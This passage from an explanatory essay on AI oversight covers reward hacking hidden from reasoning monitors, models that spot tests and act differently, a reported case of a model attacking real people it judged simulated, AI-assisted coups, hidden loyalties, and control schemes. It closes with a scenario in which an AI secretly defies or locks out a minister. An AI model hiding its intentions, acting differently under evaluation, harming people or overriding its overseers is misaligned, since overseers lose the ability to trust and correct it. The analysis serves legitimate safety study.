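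| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more than a shortcut the model plans in writing, as the developers intended, but a shortcut it takes without writing the plan down now earns the most. The model's only reason to plan in writing is that it loses 0.05 otherwise, and that loss shrinks as models become able to do more without writing.

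Baker and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning but still cheated often.

A penalty can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, 90 of which appear in its reasoning. After training with the penalty, it takes 56, of which 36 appear. The penalty has reduced shortcuts by 44%, but anyone relying on the reasoning sees a fall of 60%, because the number of hidden shortcuts has doubled from 10 to 20.

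Developers could avoid this by never grading what a model writes in its reasoning, but that rule seems hard to keep. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, notes that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Developers can instead penalise the shortcut itself when they find it in the model's work. This doesn't directly teach the model to write differently, but somebody has to recognise the shortcut without help from the reasoning. If developers penalise shortcuts they found by reading the reasoning, the model may still learn that it gets penalised for writing openly.

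### Models that recognise tests

Developers also test a model before they release it, partly because they can't watch everything it does afterwards. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In a pre-release test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

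The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test that often, or that it behaved differently as a result. A careful person might also wonder whether a strange request was genuine. But if a model did behave better when it suspected a test, the results could be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it has no suspicion, and never in the others. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in

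0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%

of runs. If it is suspicious only 20% of the time in real use, the rate there is 8%, or 20 times higher. The testers would also have about a two in three chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all in 100 runs.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating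 bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. A model that can wrongly convince itself that its victims are simulated may do the same outside a test.

More realistic tests are a partial solution. The AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models considered whether they were being tested much less often than they had with the standard version of the software. The institute also gave models tasks based on its own staff's real use of a coding agent, which helps show whether models become suspicious because of the task itself or something else in the set-up. But a test of whether a model would seize power has to offer it an apparent chance to do so, and such chances are rare in ordinary work, so a capable model may be suspicious however realistic the details are.

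### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its internal activity, the numbers its network computes as it runs. They can look for a pattern that appears when the model processes a particular idea, such as being in a test, and then check for that pattern in new situations. In principle, this could reveal that a model internally represents its situation as a possible test, even if its output never mentions one.

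Anthropic used a method of this kind on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness* gives a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, but this isn't comparable because it counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

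These readings add information that neither behaviour nor written reasoning provides. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include cases where the model acted more cautiously and cases where it took a risk because it thought the consequences weren't real. Researchers could test this by weakening the internal pattern linked to test awareness, running the same scenario again and comparing the results, though changing the network's activity might affect other things as well.

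A more basic limit of interpretability is that researchers mostly find what they know how to look for. A pattern linked to deception gives them good reason to investigate, but finding none doesn't show that the model is honest, because it may represent its plans in a way they haven't identified. Interpretability can therefore strengthen a suspicion more easily than it can establish that a system is safe. Its advantage over reading the model's reasoning is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes down. Developers would lose some of this advantage if they trained models to produce reassuring readings, for the same reason that penalising bad reasoning makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

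### Keeping capability within what people can check

If oversight gets harder as models improve, developers could slow the improvement until oversight catches up. Suppose models' abilities double every 3.6 months, and people's ability to check them doubles every 6. After a year, the models are about 10 times as capable and people are 4 times as good at checking them, so the ratio between the two has grown by a factor of 2.5. If developers lengthen the models' doubling time to 7.2 months, the models become only 3.2 times as capable in a year, and oversight gains on them. This assumes that oversight keeps improving at the same rate, which it might not, because oversight researchers also use the latest models.

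In September 2026 Amodei argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He expects progress would still seem fast, and he proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Rules for everyone are important to this plan. His company, Anthropic, has said that a pause by one developer would change who is in front without creating the wider discussion that is missing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see what it is doing and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

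In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason for somebody outside the company to set and check the limits, but it doesn't weaken the case for having them.

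On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could relax this limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

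Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the true next fragment)

perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76. These are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, so a small change on this scale can represent a very large change in ability.

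Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company that found a better training method could stay under a computing limit and still build a much stronger model, but the model's loss would probably reveal the improvement.

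Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so losses may not be comparable between companies. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

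OpenAI's research on written reasoning supports arguments both for and against limiting how low a model's perplexity can go. Lower perplexity makes a model better at reasoning without writing, so a limit would help preserve the model's reliance on written reasoning, which is one of the things monitors depend on. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes without changing its perplexity, and a limit would not prevent this. It would also not address reward-seeking, which increased during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3.

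A limit meant to keep models within what people can check should probably include direct measurements of how well people can check them. Developers could report how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, how often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers planted, and how much the model's behaviour changes when it detects signs of a test. Companies could make these numbers look better too, by training on the tests or choosing easy ones. Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could choose the tests themselves and see models before release.

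## Who holds the power if the system obeys

Oversight keeps a system under the control of the people who run it. If that system could dominate the world, so could they, and a perfectly obedient system would help them do it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country with a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If its superintelligence then escaped control, the AI might take that position instead, and most people would be powerless in either case.

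### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that work on making AI obey may reduce one danger and increase the other. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AGI would be able to dominate humanity if it tried.
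2. A misaligned AGI might well try, because control would help with most goals.
3. An aligned AGI does what the people it serves want, whatever that is.
4. Some of those people, or others who gain control of it, would use it to dominate everyone else.
5. Nobody could carry out such a plan with a badly misaligned AGI, because it would not reliably follow the plan.

The first two premises imply that misaligned AGI is dangerous, and the next two imply that aligned AGI is dangerous too. The fifth connects the two dangers by implying that alignment gives a would-be dictator something he would otherwise lack.

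The second premise has the weaknesses of the general argument about instrumental convergence, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it credible but not established. They add that misaligned AGI would be dangerous even if the premise fails. If superintelligent aliens were about to arrive and nobody could predict their intentions, few people would feel safe just because the arguments for their hostility were flawed.

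The third premise is more open to dispute. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that it follows from the definition of alignment, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the definition doesn't settle whom the system serves. If the system served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group for it to harm. This answers the argument from the definition but helps less in practice, because somebody still has to turn everyone's conflicting wishes into training and could favour some people's wishes over others'.

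The premise also depends on whether the system's goals follow later changes in what people want. Suppose a system is trained to serve an elected government, whose leader later decides to cancel the next election. A statically aligned system keeps its original goals and so might refuse to help, while a dynamically aligned one adopts the leader's new goal. Static alignment therefore makes long-term misuse harder, but it also leaves people with an outdated system when they change their minds for good reasons. Corrigibility solves that problem by letting people give the system new goals, but this also means somebody could repurpose it.

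Alignment can also be partial. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power itself but too unreliable for anyone else to seize power with it. It could also pose both dangers, carrying out one catastrophic order while remaining unsafe in other ways. So the trade-off between these dangers isn't logically necessary, and whether it exists depends on developers' methods.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment methods create a risk of misuse. Training a model to be helpful also makes it more useful to people with bad aims. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can train the model further can remove those refusals cheaply. A thief who steals the weights would have much the same control over the model as its designers, and a government could force the designers to change it. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable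 when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, seems to be an exception because it makes a model harder to redirect.

A rough calculation shows when better alignment is still worthwhile. Let *m* be the chance that a system is misaligned and takes over, and *u* the chance that people use it to take over if it is aligned. The chance of one catastrophe or the other is

m + (1 − m) × u

If *m* is 20% and *u* is 10%, the total is 28%. Reducing *m* to 5% raises the chance of misuse from 8% to 9.5%, because the system is more likely to work as intended, but the total falls to 14.5%. The total would exceed 28% only if the new method also made the system easier to abuse, raising *u* above about 24%. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which is debatable, since a human ruler would presumably want some people alive but might also want to hurt others. Still, it supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum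 and Dung's view that the trade-off isn't by itself a reason to give up on alignment. The risk of misuse does give a reason to control who can direct an aligned system.

### Why a coup would need fewer people

Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run the government, and engineers have to keep the power on. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet Union gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

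For example, take a plot that needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody does so is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. These figures are much too simple, because real people influence one another and many join a coup only once they expect it to succeed. But it is hard to dispute that the chance rises as AI replaces more people. This can happen even if the AI has no ambition of its own.

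Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a small group could get such help. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey the leader personally. This might look like ordinary modernisation, and each purchase could be legal.

A more secretive group could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it seems to serve its users or the public but favours somebody else when it matters. Testers might never create the situation that reveals the loyalty, and asking the system about its principles might not reveal it either. In the experiment with trading ships, a model kept endorsing a charter that it no longer followed. If a system with a hidden loyalty helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

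Exclusive access to an advanced AI could give a small group power even if the system had no hidden loyalty to them. The heads of an AI company, or a few officials, could set thousands of copies to work on strategy, persuasion and hacking, while their colleagues and rivals had nothing nearly as strong and perhaps didn't know the system existed.

A human coup of this kind could also make an AI takeover easier. A leader who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI has removed many of the people who could have noticed that the AI was misaligned or helped to switch it off. That leader may therefore soon lose power to the AI.

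Countries might go to war over an AI that obeys its owner, since it would be a more valuable prize than one nobody can control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a country has more reason to attack a rival's AI project if the rival can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help states make binding commitments. A system that provably refused to help its own government conquer other countries could serve as such a commitment, but foreign inspectors would need a great deal of access to confirm that it would refuse.

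### Training a system to refuse

Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure has traditionally needed. Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether people are gaining power through a fair process, remain accountable to courts, elections and a free press, and are acting openly.

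A model that refused to help anyone seize power would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces people. But it would have to recognise the attempt, which may be difficult when each copy sees only a small part of the plan. One copy might schedule lorries while another drafts a press statement and a third updates a list of passwords. A plotter could also claim that the people he wants to arrest are the real conspirators. And if the model is too suspicious, it may obstruct a lawful government dealing with a genuine emergency.

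Copies of a model are also less varied than people. Soldiers may have many different reasons to refuse, but a wording that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest. A plotter can try many wordings in private, whereas each soldier he approaches might report him.

The constitution asks Claude to refuse openly, without deceiving people or resisting shutdown or retraining, even when it thinks they are doing something seriously wrong. Whoever controls the training can therefore remove the refusal, as with any corrigible system. A system that protected its own values would be harder to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI that tried to resist misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be far more capable than the people trying to misuse it. For the same reason, people could not correct it if its idea of misuse was wrong.

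There is also commercial pressure against refusal. As they ask, who wants an assistant that intentionally resists doing what it is told? Customers may have little patience with a model that questions their authority, and governments may have even less.

### Putting human control first

Microsoft's approach relies less on the system's judgement. On 14 September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft code for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct,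 Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

These rules address the behaviour seen at Hugging Face, where agents treated restrictions as obstacles. They are easier to test than a rule about legitimacy, since a tester can observe whether a model stops when told to. But nobody knows how well they will work, because Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the draft to guide development from 2027.

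Putting human control first assumes that the right humans are in control. They could instead be a general who has arrested the elected government or an employee who has stolen a password. A system can check whether somebody holds a valid password or office, but a person who holds both may still be abusing them. The duty to fail a task rather than work around the rules could help if the rules protect courts, auditors and other checks, and if the person giving the order can't rewrite the rules alone.

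Both companies' documents ask models to accept shutdown. Requests for active help from a person with real authority are harder cases.

### Dividing authority

Another answer is to require several people to agree before a system takes certain actions. The table assumes five overseers who decide independently. Each has a 5% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of withholding approval from a good one.

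| Approvals needed | Abusive order goes through | Good order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

In the top row, each of five people can command the system alone, so spreading access widely does not by itself divide authority. Releasing a model's weights to everyone has a similar weakness. It prevents a monopoly but gives many more people the chance to misuse the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect is uncertain.

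Requiring approval from three of five overseers seems like a good compromise, provided the overseers are independent. If a president can dismiss any three of them and appoint friends, the rule does little to limit the president's power. The rule also has to cover the system's training and the machines it runs on. Otherwise, an engineer with direct access could bypass all five overseers.

Different actions may need different thresholds for agreement among overseers. It makes sense to let any one overseer pause a system, because the others can usually restart it, and to require broad agreement to remove a safeguard. But even a pause can do harm if the system is running a hospital or an air defence network, so no single threshold will suit every use.

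### Audit and law

Outside audits and the law can help when everyone inside an organisation has the same interests. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want evaluators to consider misuse by a system's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users.

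They also argue that many legal and social measures reduce both misuse and misalignment, such as independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and less intense competition between companies and states. They expect these measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Institutions might be unable to restrain a superhuman system once it was trying to disempower people, but a would-be dictator still has to get access to one and avoid being stopped first.

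All this assumes that auditors can find the problem and that courts can enforce the rules. An auditor may miss a hidden loyalty if they can't interpret the network's weights, or if they see only the version the company chooses to show. The law is weakest when the government itself is seizing power, because the government may control the police who are supposed to enforce judgments against it. The law is therefore most useful early, while the people it restrains still need others to cooperate.

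### An order to switch off a check

Suppose a lawfully appointed defence minister runs her department through an AI system. The system automatically sends a record of her orders to an inspector, who reports to parliament. She tells the system to stop sending the record, explaining that someone in the inspector's office is leaking it and that the leaks are endangering soldiers, which may be true.

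A purely obedient system stops sending the record. If the leak is real, the soldiers are safer. If the minister is preparing to keep power by force, she has cut off important evidence with one instruction. In the past she would have needed a technician, who might have asked a lawyer whether the order was legal.

A system bound by a code like Microsoft's might obey or refuse a minister's order, depending on its rules. If the rules list the record as a safeguard that she can't suspend alone, the system must refuse. If they give her authority over the department's safeguards, her order counts as human control and the system carries it out.

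A system with its own values would consider what the order might lead to. It could refuse openly, suggest sending the record only to the chief inspector, and carry on with its other work. This is close to what Anthropic asks for in its constitution. The minister could still shut the system down or replace it, but she would probably need other people's help, and they might ask why.

A system that acted more on its own judgement might secretly keep sending the record, or lock the minister out. This could save the country's democracy if she was planning a coup, but if she was telling the truth, an unelected machine would have overruled an accountable minister and endangered soldiers. Anybody able to fake evidence of a coup could also use such a system to remove an innocent minister. An open refusal does less damage when the system is wrong, so people can reasonably allow it even if they are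 less confident in the system's values.

If oversight were divided between the inspector and a judge, the system would pass the request to both and keep sending the record until they agreed to a change. If the judge found evidence of a leak, the record could go to someone outside the inspector's office. The soldiers would remain in danger while the judge decided, so the overseers would need a fast emergency procedure, which a dishonest minister might try to exploit.

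Refusal and divided authority can support each other. A system that refuses gives the inspector and the judge time to act, and with their decision, it doesn't have to work out alone whether the minister is honest. But if the minister also controls the system's training and the machines it runs on, she can replace it with one that sends the inspector nothing.
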